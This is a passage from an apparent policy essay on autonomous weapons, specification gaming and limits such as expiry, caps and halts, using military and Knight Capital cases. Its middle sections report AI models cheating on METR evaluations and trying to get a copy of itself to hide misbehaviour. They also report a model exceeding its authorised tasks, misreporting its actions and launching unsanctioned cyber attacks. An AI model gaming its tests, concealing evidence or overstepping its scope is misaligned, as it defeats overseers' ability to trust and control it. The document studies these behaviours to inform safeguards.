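The fourth premise of the argument for advance judgment is that the machine applies the rule as its author intended. A limit on how long or how widely a weapon may search protects people only if this premise holds. The invented doctrine statement for the strait failed when it matched a friendly jet with a broken transponder, but the ship's software was not searching for such a case. Other software searches for the course of action that earns the highest score, and that search can lead directly to cases the rule-writer missed.

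### A good score for the wrong reason

Specification gaming means meeting the literal terms of an objective or rule while defeating its purpose. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol did this in an evaluation published in June 2026 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do (METR, 2026). METR scored the model on software tasks to learn whether it could do the work. In some tasks, the model exploited flaws in the test environment to get information about the expected answer, so it could score well without doing the work.

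METR measures a model's ability by the length of task it can complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol's result was about 11.3 hours if its cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considers neither number robust, and 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can measure. Still, someone who looked only at the scores would have rated the model about 24 times as highly as someone who checked how it got them.

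Gaming the rules differs from both malfunction and disobedience. The Patriot system at Dhahran malfunctioned: a timing error built up in its software, so it failed to do what its designers had specified, and a patch could fix it. A disobedient system breaks a rule that plainly covers the case. METR's definition of cheating combines these categories, because it covers both exploiting bugs and using strategies that the task disallows. A commander needs to tell these failures apart because the remedies differ. Engineers can repair a fault or block a forbidden action, but a system that games its rules has no fault to repair and has done nothing forbidden.

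Optimization can also turn a rare gap in the rules into a common one. Suppose a patrol vehicle can choose among 1,000 routes, and on one of them the rules give a bad result. A vehicle that picks routes at random will take that one about once in 1,000 trips. Software that scores all the routes and picks the best will take it every time if it scores highest. Testers who tried 100 different routes at random would have a 10 per cent chance of finding it.

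### Two engagements or six

An invented case shows how this could happen under rules of engagement. A commander sends an uncrewed armed vehicle to protect a supply road for a week. It may fire only in self-defence, against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Its planning software gains one point for each hostile the vehicle destroys and loses ten for each rule the vehicle breaks. Before the vehicle sets out, the software compares three plans.

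| Plan | Hostiles destroyed | Rules broken | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol the road | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Drive close to suspected fighters until they appear threatening | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Fire at anyone carrying a rifle | 9 | 3 | −21 |

The penalty discourages firing at everyone with a rifle, but not driving close to people, which gets the highest score. When an armed machine drives straight at a group of men, some of them will raise their weapons, and the vehicle may then defend itself. The rules permit all six engagements. But the commander wanted a safe road, and some of the six men may have been villagers guarding their homes, with no plan to attack it.

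A heavier penalty would not change the choice. If a plan destroys $E$ hostiles and breaks $B$ rules, and each breach costs $P$ points, its score is

$$S = E - PB$$

Patrolling and driving close both have $B = 0$, so driving close scores 6 and patrolling scores 2 whether the penalty for a breach is ten points or a million. The size of the penalty matters only if driving close carries some risk of a real breach. With a ten-point penalty, the software would switch to patrolling once the expected number of breaches from driving close rose above 0.4 a week, and with a 100-point penalty the threshold would be 0.04.

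Checking each shot would not help either. Arkin's ethical governor would permit all six shots, because the problem is the route that led to them. The shots might not count as unintended engagements under Directive 3000.09, since the operators intended the vehicle to fire at people who threatened it.

The obvious response is to forbid the behaviour. Suppose the commander adds rules one at a time, each after seeing what the software did under the previous ones.

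| Latest rule added | Highest-scoring plan left | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Drive close to suspected fighters | 6 |
| Do not drive within 100 metres of people who are not attacking | Park by the only well before dawn, so that people have to come close | 5 |
| Do not park near wells, markets or homes | Follow the same men at 101 metres until one of them turns on the vehicle | 4 |
| Do not follow anyone for more than ten minutes | Follow each group for nine minutes, then find another | 3 |

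The vehicle provokes fewer fights under each rule, but every plan in the table still beats the patrol's score of 2. The commander has to forbid every plan that scores higher than patrolling, because the software can use any that it finds still permitted. The rules also interfere with the mission, since a vehicle that must stay 100 metres from peaceful people cannot drive past them on the road it is guarding.

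Changing what earns points is a better repair, but a difficult one. If shots in self-defence earned nothing, no plan could score above zero, and the software could do as well by leaving the vehicle at its base. If the vehicle earned a point for each truck that arrived safely, it would gain nothing directly from a fight. But trucks might be safest when villagers are too frightened to use the road. Somebody would then have to decide how much fear is acceptable to get one more truck through. The commander may never have considered that question, which makes it an example of the unsettled aims Hart described.

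### Rules that depend on another person's reaction

Driving close works because of how the self-defence rules are structured. *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016), from the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, draws on interviews with about 50 soldiers, veterans, journalists and other experts about the American rule on hostile intent. It points out that the rule requires troops to interpret someone else's conduct and react to it, but does not set standards for how troops may behave proactively. A machine that can influence the other person's conduct can therefore create the condition that permits it to fire.

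The definition of "imminent" affects how easily the vehicle can do so. Under the SROE, an imminent threat need not be immediate, and the clinic thinks this definition is too broad. A strict test would let the vehicle fire only when someone aimed at it, while a looser one might also let it fire at a man who ran indoors to fetch a rifle. When an armed vehicle approaches, more men will probably run indoors for rifles than take aim at it.

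The positive identification rule may not be a separate safeguard from the self-defence rule. According to an Army handbook that the clinic cites, troops can positively identify a target either by its affiliation with a known enemy group or by recognising a hostile act or hostile intent. One provoked reaction can therefore satisfy both rules.

Soldiers can unintentionally provoke behavior that they then mistake for hostility. When troops break into a house, frightened residents may shout, run or confront them. In Afghanistan in December 2010, a joint operation killed 15 people, and investigators from the NATO-led force found that seven were civilians "killed due to 'hostile intent'". Drivers who failed to stop at checkpoints included people with faulty brakes, people who could not hear warning shots over their car radios, and people rushing a pregnant woman to hospital. Planning software trained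 on records that listed such shootings as justified could learn that surprising people leads to permitted engagements.

The clinic wants a narrower definition of "imminent" and a test that requires both the capability and the intention to cause harm, as the Sanremo handbook does. A capability test would protect an unarmed man who runs away, but it would protect fewer people where many civilians carry guns.

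Some evidence supports restricting what troops themselves do. Commanders in Afghanistan issued directives that limited night raids, air strikes and the use of force at checkpoints. The UN recorded 98 civilian deaths in searches and raids by pro-government forces in 2009 and 37 in 2013, and the clinic attributes part of the decline to the directives. The unclassified parts of those directives did not explicitly discuss hostile intent.

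The commander could impose a simpler restriction on an uncrewed vehicle by letting it respond only to a hostile act, even if that meant being shot at first. Captains may fire first because waiting could kill their crews, as it did on the Stark, but the vehicle has no crew. Under this restriction, driving close would lead to fewer engagements, though probably still some, since frightened people sometimes shoot. The army would also lose more vehicles.

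### Self-defence strikes in Syria

People can also learn which description of a target gets a strike approved. Before an American strike in Syria during the war against Islamic State, drones were supposed to watch the target, sometimes for days, while analysts tried to tell fighters from civilians and lawyers reviewed the attack. But troops who claimed imminent danger could skip much of this and call in aircraft directly, according to The Irish Times' *US covered up devastating air strike in Syria in 2019*, which reprints a New York Times investigation from November 2021.

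Task Force 9, a secret special operations unit, coordinated the ground offensives and called in strikes. An Air Force officer who reviewed those strikes told the newspaper that by late 2018 the task force was claiming self-defence for about 80 per cent of them, although its soldiers were usually well behind the front lines. A former officer in the task force said it interpreted "hostile intent" broadly. A car driving miles from friendly forces could sometimes qualify.

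In December 2021 the New York Times reported on Talon Anvil, the task force's strike cell. At a Pentagon briefing the next day, a reporter asked whether there had been a unit that did not care about civilian casualties. The press secretary, John Kirby, twice declined to discuss the report. He said the department took civilian harm seriously and had to do better.

The 80 per cent figure does not prove that anyone gamed the rules, because the task force could also invoke self-defence on behalf of the Syrian Democratic Forces, the local allies who were doing most of the fighting at the front. CBS News describes a study of the battle of Raqqa which found that the coalition made such strikes on a shortened timeline and had too few of its own troops on the ground to tell fighters from civilians reliably. Those conditions cause mistakes even when strikes are labelled honestly. Better evidence of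 gaming would be a list of strikes that commanders refused and the task force then resubmitted as self-defence. Commanders did sometimes refuse permission, but no such list appears to be public.

The two sides disagree most sharply about a strike near the town of Baghuz on 18 March 2019. At about 10:00, the local allies reported that they were in danger of being overrun. An officer watching a standard-definition drone feed saw no civilians and ordered an attack. A jet dropped a 500-pound bomb, then two 2,000-pound bombs about five minutes later. US Central Command eventually said that 80 people had died. It counted 16 as fighters and four as civilians, and said the status of the other 60 was unclear.

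People who had seen footage from a better drone told the New York Times that it showed two or three men with rifles near a crowd, and that the men did not appear to be attacking anyone. Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer, alleged that senior officials had "intentionally and systematically circumvented the deliberate strike process". He also said that a unit had entered false information in the strike log. If it did, the unit was disobeying the rules rather than gaming them, because it lied about the facts.

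General Michael Garrett reviewed the strike for the Secretary of Defense and rejected the allegations. In U.S. Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022), he found that the ground commander had acted within defensive ROE that the President had authorised. He also found that the commander had repeatedly received confirmation that no civilians were in the area, and had relied on partly inaccurate data through no fault of his own. He found late reports and missed administrative steps, but no attempt at concealment. The Pentagon disciplined nobody, according to VOA. It published only a summary of the review, which Human Rights Watch's *Flawed Military Review of Civilian Casualties in Syria* (2022) criticised as part of a continuing failure of accountability.

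Garrett examined the Baghuz strikes, not the task force's general use of self-defence. The former task force officer said that a secret report by an inspector general had examined CIA officers' complaints about roughly ten other incidents and found every strike legal. If both findings are right, a score that subtracted points for broken rules would have subtracted none for these strikes.

Korsak and the CIA officers could at least object to what they saw. Another officer noticed the 80 per cent share by looking across many strikes. A lawyer reviewing one strike at a time could easily have missed it. Anyone supervising an autonomous weapon would likewise need to track how often it fires in self-defence, as well as whether each shot was permitted.

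Somalia may be another example. *War Powers far from a Hot Battlefield* (2019) describes four American strikes there in 2015 and 2016 that officials justified as the defence of US and African Union troops. Later reporting suggested that self-defence had become the rationale for a wider set of operations.

### The "rogue drone" story

In 2023 a widely repeated story seemed to show a military AI system gaming its rules. Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying targets and killed its operator for getting in the way. Gizmodo Australia quotes a version in which the drone then lost points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to restrain it.

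No such test took place. An Air Force spokesperson denied it, The Guardian reported, and Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke". He had been describing a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military, according to PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all*. He added that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

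Like the patrol vehicle, the drone switches to another plan when one is forbidden. Both examples are invented, so neither shows how often real systems behave this way. The drone story also depends on an odd design, in which the drone may fire unless the operator forbids it. If the drone needed the operator's approval for each shot, destroying the tower would stop it from earning more points.

### How recent models treat their instructions

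Real evidence of this behavior comes from general-purpose AI models, which are not weapons. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own documentation also acknowledges some cheating. METR believes the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so it would be a mistake to treat the rate as a fixed property of the model. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

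METR warns that if later models misbehave much less, they may have learned to evade detection. OpenAI told METR of attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, and METR saw the model reason about the evaluation itself. Officials who approve a weapon based on tests would have a similar problem if its software could distinguish a test from a real patrol.

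In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it had also become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping short. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope and still have it push through obstacles. Armed forces would also want both qualities, since a drone that turns back at the first difficulty is of little use.

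Tests of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, bear more directly on writing ROE. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulated cyber exercises that the UK's AI Security Institute ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards. The model carried out unsanctioned attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The institute noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

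"Not explicitly forbidden" is close to the permissive approach of the SROE, which relies on commanders to recognise what their superiors would obviously not want. The restrictive Sanremo approach would be safer for a system that treats silence as permission, but it would not be enough. In some of the British tests, the model continued its attacks after testers had told it that anything not listed as in scope was off limits. That was disobedience, which clearer wording would probably not have prevented. The Sanremo approach also still permits self-defence, which the patrol vehicle exploited.

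### Weapons that follow fixed rules

Defenders of current weapons can reply that these examples involve a different kind of machine. Aegis doctrine statements, the Phalanx gun and Patriot's automatic mode compare tracks with stored conditions. They do not earn points or choose among plans. A Phalanx cannot steer the ship towards a fishing boat to make the boat look threatening. This is a good reply for ship defence, where machine speed is hardest to avoid, because an incoming missile is already attacking and the defensive system has little chance to provoke the attack.

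Optimization can still shape a fixed rule before anyone installs it. Suppose a contractor runs thousands of simulated attacks and keeps whichever thresholds stop the most missiles. If the simulations contain very few airliners or returning jets, those thresholds may make the weapon fire early at almost anything fast. The weapon would apply its rule exactly, but the search that produced the rule would have exploited a gap in the simulations. Officers at least have a chance to catch this, because they can read a threshold and ask why it is so broad.

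The patrol vehicle could exploit its rules because its score counted engagements and it chose its own route. Fixed defensive guns have neither feature, but armed forces are working on machines that choose where to go. The Guardian's 2023 report mentions that the US military had recently used AI to control an F-16 fighter. In its April 2026 targeting doctrine, the Pentagon also expects AI to initiate actions. Neither development means a weapon will earn points for destroying things. Engineers could give it a fixed route, or a planner that minimises contact with people.

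Directive 3000.09 may exempt some of these machines from its closest scrutiny. An uncrewed, operator-supervised boat that chose its own course could qualify for the exemption for defending uncrewed vessels. If its planner earned points for each enemy drone destroyed, it might steer the boat towards drones because doing so produced more permitted engagements than patrolling. The service that owns the boat could check for this by comparing trials in which the planner sets the course with trials in which an officer does. If the boat fires three times as often on the planner's courses, the service should find out why before deploying it.

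## Limits, expiry and halting when conditions change

Comparing the boat's courses with an officer's might expose one recurring error before deployment, but its rules will have other gaps that nobody has found. A commander can still limit the harm from those gaps. Permission to fire can end at a set time, apply only inside a set area, or cover only a set number of engagements. A weapon can also stop when it loses contact or meets conditions it wasn't tested in. None of these measures requires anyone to predict what will go wrong. But any of them can also stop a weapon when people need it, and holding fire can be deadly, as it was for the 37 people who died on the Stark.

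### Expiry, areas and caps

A standing order stays in force until somebody cancels it, so the weapon keeps firing even if everyone has forgotten the order. If the authorisation has an expiry time, the weapon stops unless somebody renews it, which protects against changes that nobody has noticed or passed on, such as a ceasefire. This protection fails when officers renew out of habit. An officer who has renewed an order fifteen times in one night may renew it again without checking whether anything has changed.

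A geographic box confines a weapon to an area that somebody has assessed and keeps a long search from straying into a town. It works only if the weapon can locate itself accurately. If an enemy broadcasts false navigation signals that shift the weapon's estimate of its position by 2 km while it searches a box 10 km wide, a fifth of the ground it covers will lie outside the box. A box also does not protect refugees who walk into it after the assessment.

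A cap stops the weapon after a set number of engagements. It cannot prevent the first mistake, but it limits how many times the weapon repeats it. Ten drones with a cap of 10 each can still make 100 mistakes. They could share a single count, but then the cap would depend on the radio links between them.

Directive 3000.09 does not mention caps, but Scharre (2023) notes that its wording allows limits other than time and area, so a commander could presumably set a cap.

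### What a cap saves and what it costs

Suppose a force makes 120 engagements an hour, and the facts change just after an officer issues its orders. As in the earlier example of revision lag, headquarters needs four hours to replace the orders.

| Limit on the order | Firing stops after | Engagements under the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours | 480 |
| Expires after 15 minutes | 15 minutes | At most 30 |
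| Cap of 10 | 5 minutes | 10 |

The expiry figure is a maximum because the facts might change partway through the 15 minutes. It also assumes that nobody renews the order by mistake. An officer who renews it every time will bring the total back to 480 engagements. If the officer has an even chance of noticing the problem at each renewal, the average is 60, and if the chance is one in ten, the average is about 244.

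Suppose the order was right, and an enemy fires 40 missiles at even intervals over 20 minutes. The force capped at ten engagements stops after the tenth missile, and the other 30 arrive unopposed. If the force instead has a 15-minute authorisation that began with the attack, the last ten arrive unopposed unless someone renews it.

Whether the cap is worth having depends partly on how likely the order is to be wrong. Let $S$ be the number of mistakes the cap prevents if the order is wrong, and $U$ the number of missiles it lets through if the order is right. If a mistake and an unopposed missile are equally bad, the cap reduces harm when the chance of a wrong order is greater than

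$$\frac{U}{U+S}$$

If every engagement under the wrong order is a mistake, the cap prevents 470 mistakes and is worth having when the chance that the order is wrong exceeds 6 per cent. If only one engagement in 20 is a mistake, the cap prevents about 23.5, and the threshold rises to 56 per cent. The calculation overstates the harm the cap does, because it assumes that a large attack comes whenever the order is right. It still suggests that a low cap makes little sense for a ship's missile defence, where orders are seldom badly wrong and an unopposed missile may sink the ship.

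A warning before the cap takes effect would reduce the harm the cap could do. If the system alerts an officer at the seventh engagement, the officer has two minutes to raise the cap before the eleventh missile. This works if the missiles come one at a time, but not if all 40 arrive together. An enemy who knows about the cap could also use it up with ten cheap drones before sending the real attack.

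A better design might set different caps for different kinds of track. The ship could have no cap for objects that skim the waves at 850 metres per second, since almost nothing but a missile does that. For tracks that might be crewed aircraft, a cap of one would require someone to check the track before a second shot. That cap would not have saved the Tornado, but a similar one shared by all the Patriot batteries in Iraq might have prevented the shot at White's jet.

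### Conditions outside the tests

Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to stop or ask its operator if it cannot complete an engagement within its limits. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override a machine, from indirect control, which is the trust people can place in the machine's performance. They interpret the requirement to stop or ask, which was already in the 2012 directive, as direct control. A weapon that halts outside its tested conditions would combine the two, because people would rely on its tested performance until it halted and on an operator after that.

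To build such a halt, engineers record the conditions the tests covered, such as wave height, the number of aircraft in view and the amount of radar interference. The software then compares current conditions with that record. If the tests covered up to 40 tracks and the screen shows 70, the system can return control to the crew. This protects against changes that the sensors can measure.

Unfamiliar combinations of conditions are much harder to handle. If six conditions matter and engineers divide each into five bands, there are 15,625 combinations, and 2,000 test runs can cover at most 13 per cent of them. A weapon would seldom work if it halted at every untested combination, but if it halted only when a single measurement left its tested range, it would still fire at the jet with the broken transponder, because the jet's speed, height and course are all ordinary.

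At machine speed there is no time to ask the operator, so the commander has to decide beforehand whether a defensive weapon should hold fire on an unfamiliar object. An enemy can also create unfamiliar conditions, for example by jamming the radar more heavily than the testers did.

### When communications fail

Someone has to choose in advance what a weapon will do by default if it loses contact, because it cannot receive new instructions then. Directive 3000.09 has had no separate rule on lost contact since 2023. The table compares four possible defaults for a hypothetical uncrewed boat guarding a harbour.

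| Default | If the enemy is jamming the link to cover an attack | If a ceasefire has just begun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on under the last order | The boat defends the harbour | The boat may break the ceasefire |
| Hold fire | The attack gets through | The boat does no harm |
| Return to base | The harbour loses its guard | The boat does no harm |
| Fire only at whatever attacks it | The boat defends itself but not the harbour | The boat probably does no harm |

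No default is best in both situations, and the boat cannot detect which one it is in. Carrying on protects the harbour best but puts everyone else at more risk than holding fire would. An enemy that learns the default can trigger it by jamming the boat. If every boat has the same default, one powerful jammer could disarm them all.

Links also fail for harmless reasons, such as bad weather or a loose cable. A boat that went home after every brief interruption would be a poor guard. A reasonable compromise is for the boat to carry on for a limited time and then hold fire. With a 15-minute limit, the enemy would have to jam the link for that long to disarm the boat, and the boat could break a ceasefire for no longer than that. The right limit depends on how likely each situation is, which a commander in the area may know better than the boat's designers.

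### Circuit breakers

Stock exchanges face a similar problem because software trades faster than people can follow. In the Flash Crash of 2010, interacting trading programs set off a market collapse. Exchanges then adopted circuit breakers that pause trading in an individual stock when its price moves too fast. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that these circuit breakers suggest a promising approach for military AI.

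Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, is more doubtful. In Foreign Policy (2018), he warned of a "flash war" and observed that battlefields lack these fail-safes. He later said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that financial markets can halt trading, but armed forces have no good way to pause the fighting.

A pause in combat differs from a trading halt mainly because no authority can stop both sides of a battle. A stock exchange controls the place where everyone trades, so when it pauses a stock, buyers and sellers stop together and nobody gains by being the last to stop. If a ship's system pauses because events are moving too fast, the enemy's missiles keep coming. The enemy also has a strong reason to cause a pause, and a trigger based on sudden activity would tend to disarm the ship just as an attack began.

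Two governments could agree in advance on signals that would make both their forces hold fire. This might work between rivals who want to avoid an accidental war. It would be much less useful once they were fighting on purpose, because either side could send the signal to gain a few minutes.

### Knight Capital's missing switch

A firm can also stop its own trading without anyone else's agreement, which is closer to what a commander can do. Knight Capital had limits but had not connected them to a switch that would stop its trading, and in August 2012 its faulty software kept sending orders for 45 minutes. *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) put the loss at $440 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, later put it at more than $460 million.

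The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes several chances to prevent or limit the loss. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, which left old, defective code running there. From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

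Many of the unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to anything that could stop new orders. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If they had built up at an even rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Senior staff saw the account growing, but the monitoring screen did not show the limit, gave no automatic alert and fell behind when trading was heavy.

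Staff then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those too. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

An automatic cap would almost certainly have saved Knight most of the money, and if it had tripped by mistake, Knight would have lost only some business for an hour. The comparison fits a weapon that hunts for targets, because a false halt usually means only a missed opportunity. It fits a ship's missile defence badly, because a false halt there may get the crew killed.

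### Rehearsing surprises

Rehearsal can reveal gaps in the rules while they are still easy to fix. Officers test the rules in simulation against events the rule writers did not expect, such as a surrender by radio or a friendly aircraft where none should be. Someone else should invent these events, because the rule writers would tend to overlook the same things they missed when writing the rules.

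Crews need to rehearse the limits too. In an exercise, trainers could cut the radio link or let an authorisation expire during a simulated attack, then time how long the crew takes to restore the link or renew the authorisation. If that takes four minutes and a missile arrives every 30 seconds, eight missiles arrive while the weapon is not firing. A captain who knew this would want either a faster renewal procedure or a longer authorisation.

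Organisations can waste such lessons, as Knight did. In October 2011 it ran a weekend disaster-recovery test. One trading desk kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, Knight fixed that fault but did not examine whether its systems could send other mistaken orders. Similarly, its reviews of its safeguards mostly listed the existing controls and checked that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order-sending software itself malfunctioned.

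Even a good rehearsal includes only surprises that somebody thought of. Similarly, Scharre says in the 80,000 Hours interview that a system may do well in testing and still meet an enemy whose behaviour nobody can know beforehand. Rehearsal is probably better at showing whether a crew can stop and restart a weapon than at predicting why the crew will have to.

### Different control for different weapons

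The same limit can be sensible for one weapon and dangerous for another, so a single standard of human control for all of them is hard to defend. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a report for ICRAC, propose varying the standard. They adapt five levels from Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the targets and starts any attack.
2. Software suggests targets, and a person chooses among them.
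3. Software selects a target, and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects and engages targets, while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. Software selects and attacks targets according to goals that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

Under the proposal, every weapon would need control at level 1 or 2 unless states had agreed internationally on an exception. Each exception would be an if-then rule about what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Level 4 might be acceptable for purely defensive systems such as Phalanx. Attacks on people or crewed targets would require level 3 as a minimum, even on the high seas or in a desert with no civilians, so that a person could check whether anyone was surrendering or wounded. Loitering, machine learning and swarming would count in favour of level 1 or 2 because they make a weapon less predictable.

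Amoroso and Tamburrini reject level 5, and with it the strongest form of the argument for advance judgment. They consider the Dutch government's version of the "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack, largely unhelpful when a weapon pursues targets that turn up later. They allow one exception, when limits on time and area are so strict that a person is still clearly making the targeting decision. This exception would cover a salvo of missiles that divides up a particular line of tanks, but clearly not the Harpy, which searches a district for nine hours.

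Britain's Brimstone missile shows that rules of engagement can force a change in a weapon's design. An earlier version found its own targets, which was incompatible with the rules for the campaign in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that would let a person select the target with a laser.

The proposal is a good way to keep missile defences without also approving weapons that hunt people. But "defensive" is too broad a test for level 4, because the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was defending itself. A safer rule would depend on the target, allowing level 4 for objects that are almost certainly missiles and requiring level 3, whenever there is time, for anything that might have a crew. Amoroso and Tamburrini also concede that some attacks come too fast for a person to follow, and suggest special displays for those systems, such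 as colours that show how closely an object resembles a known projectile. These may help an operator who has ten seconds to decide, but a veto that must be used within three seconds will still not be very meaningful.

The exceptions are also rules written in advance, so they can go out of date, for instance when a ship leaves the open sea for a crowded strait. They need international agreement, which the UN talks have not produced. Under the proposal, states would declare which weapons they treat as exceptions, and perhaps keep records of each engagement for inspectors, to make cheating harder.

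### When an operator should override

Level 4 control does little good if the operator does not know when to use the veto. The Department of Defense requires clear procedures for switching off a weapon's functions, and its AI principles require that people be able to deactivate a system that shows "unintended behavior". Neither requirement specifies how much evidence of a fault an operator needs before doing so.

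Operators add the most when they have information that the software lacks. An operator who has just heard that a damaged jet is returning should stop an engagement if the target could be that jet. Doubt based on data the software has already processed is a weaker reason to stop, since on the Vincennes the system's data were right and the crew's reports were wrong. If the ship can still intercept the object a minute later, stopping adds little risk and leaves time to check.

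At machine speed, an operator can seldom judge a single shot, but may have several minutes to judge whether the system as a whole has gone wrong. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a standing order is wrong, and that 5 per cent of engagements are mistakes under a right order and 90 per cent under a wrong one. If the first engagement is a mistake, the chance that the order is wrong rises to about 15 per cent, and if the second is too, it rises to 77 per cent. These figures are illustrative and treat the two mistakes as independent, but a captain could use similar estimates to decide before the fighting starts how many mistakes should prompt a change. After one mistake, the crew might go back to approving each shot where time allows. After two, they might turn the firing key to red to stop the system firing, unless missiles were on the way.

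The trigger depends on learning of mistakes quickly. A pilot who ejects may be able to report the error within minutes, but a sunken fishing boat may go unreported for days. Crews therefore also need to watch for indirect signs, such as engagements in places where no enemy should be.

Switching the system off should also be simple, and the crew should not try to repair it while it can still fire. Knight's staff tried to repair their trading system while it was still sending orders.

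### Draft procedures from the Australian Army

Detailed suggestions for the person in the chair appear in a 2026 article in The Cove. It imagines a commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that a partner country's AI has recommended, and a legal officer who has 30 seconds to advise. The article says published Australian doctrine does not yet set a standard for that moment, and offers five draft procedures for units to try:

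- The operator reads out the recommendation, the system's confidence, the name of the model and the source of its data. The commander acknowledges each item before authorising the strike.
- Staff flag a target if the training data came from a partner or an unknown source, or if somebody recently updated the model. The flag adds paperwork and can trigger a later review, but it does not stop the strike.
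- A second person must agree to strikes above a set threshold, such as a certain probability of civilian harm.
- The legal officer asks five set questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. The last asks what the officer would want to know with ten more seconds.
- After a strike, the unit records the model, its confidence and the checks that people made, so that higher headquarters can compare cases.

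The second person is probably the most useful safeguard, provided that the two people do not rely on the same screen. The five legal questions may take too long, since 30 seconds leaves only six seconds to ask and answer each one. An officer who has rehearsed them might manage, but the answers could become a recitation. The United States made a similar point at the UN talks, saying that an operator who reflexively approves a system's recommendations exercises little if any judgment (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh).

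All five procedures apply where a person must approve a strike, so they do not cover when to halt a weapon that is already choosing its own targets. Some would carry over with small changes. For example, a recent model update could suspend a standing authorisation until somebody had checked the updated model, instead of only adding paperwork. The Cove similarly suggests that Australia repeat the legal review of a targeting tool in service when the model behind it changes. The records could also help set override triggers, because a headquarters comparing 50 units might see a pattern of mistakes that no single crew had met more than once.
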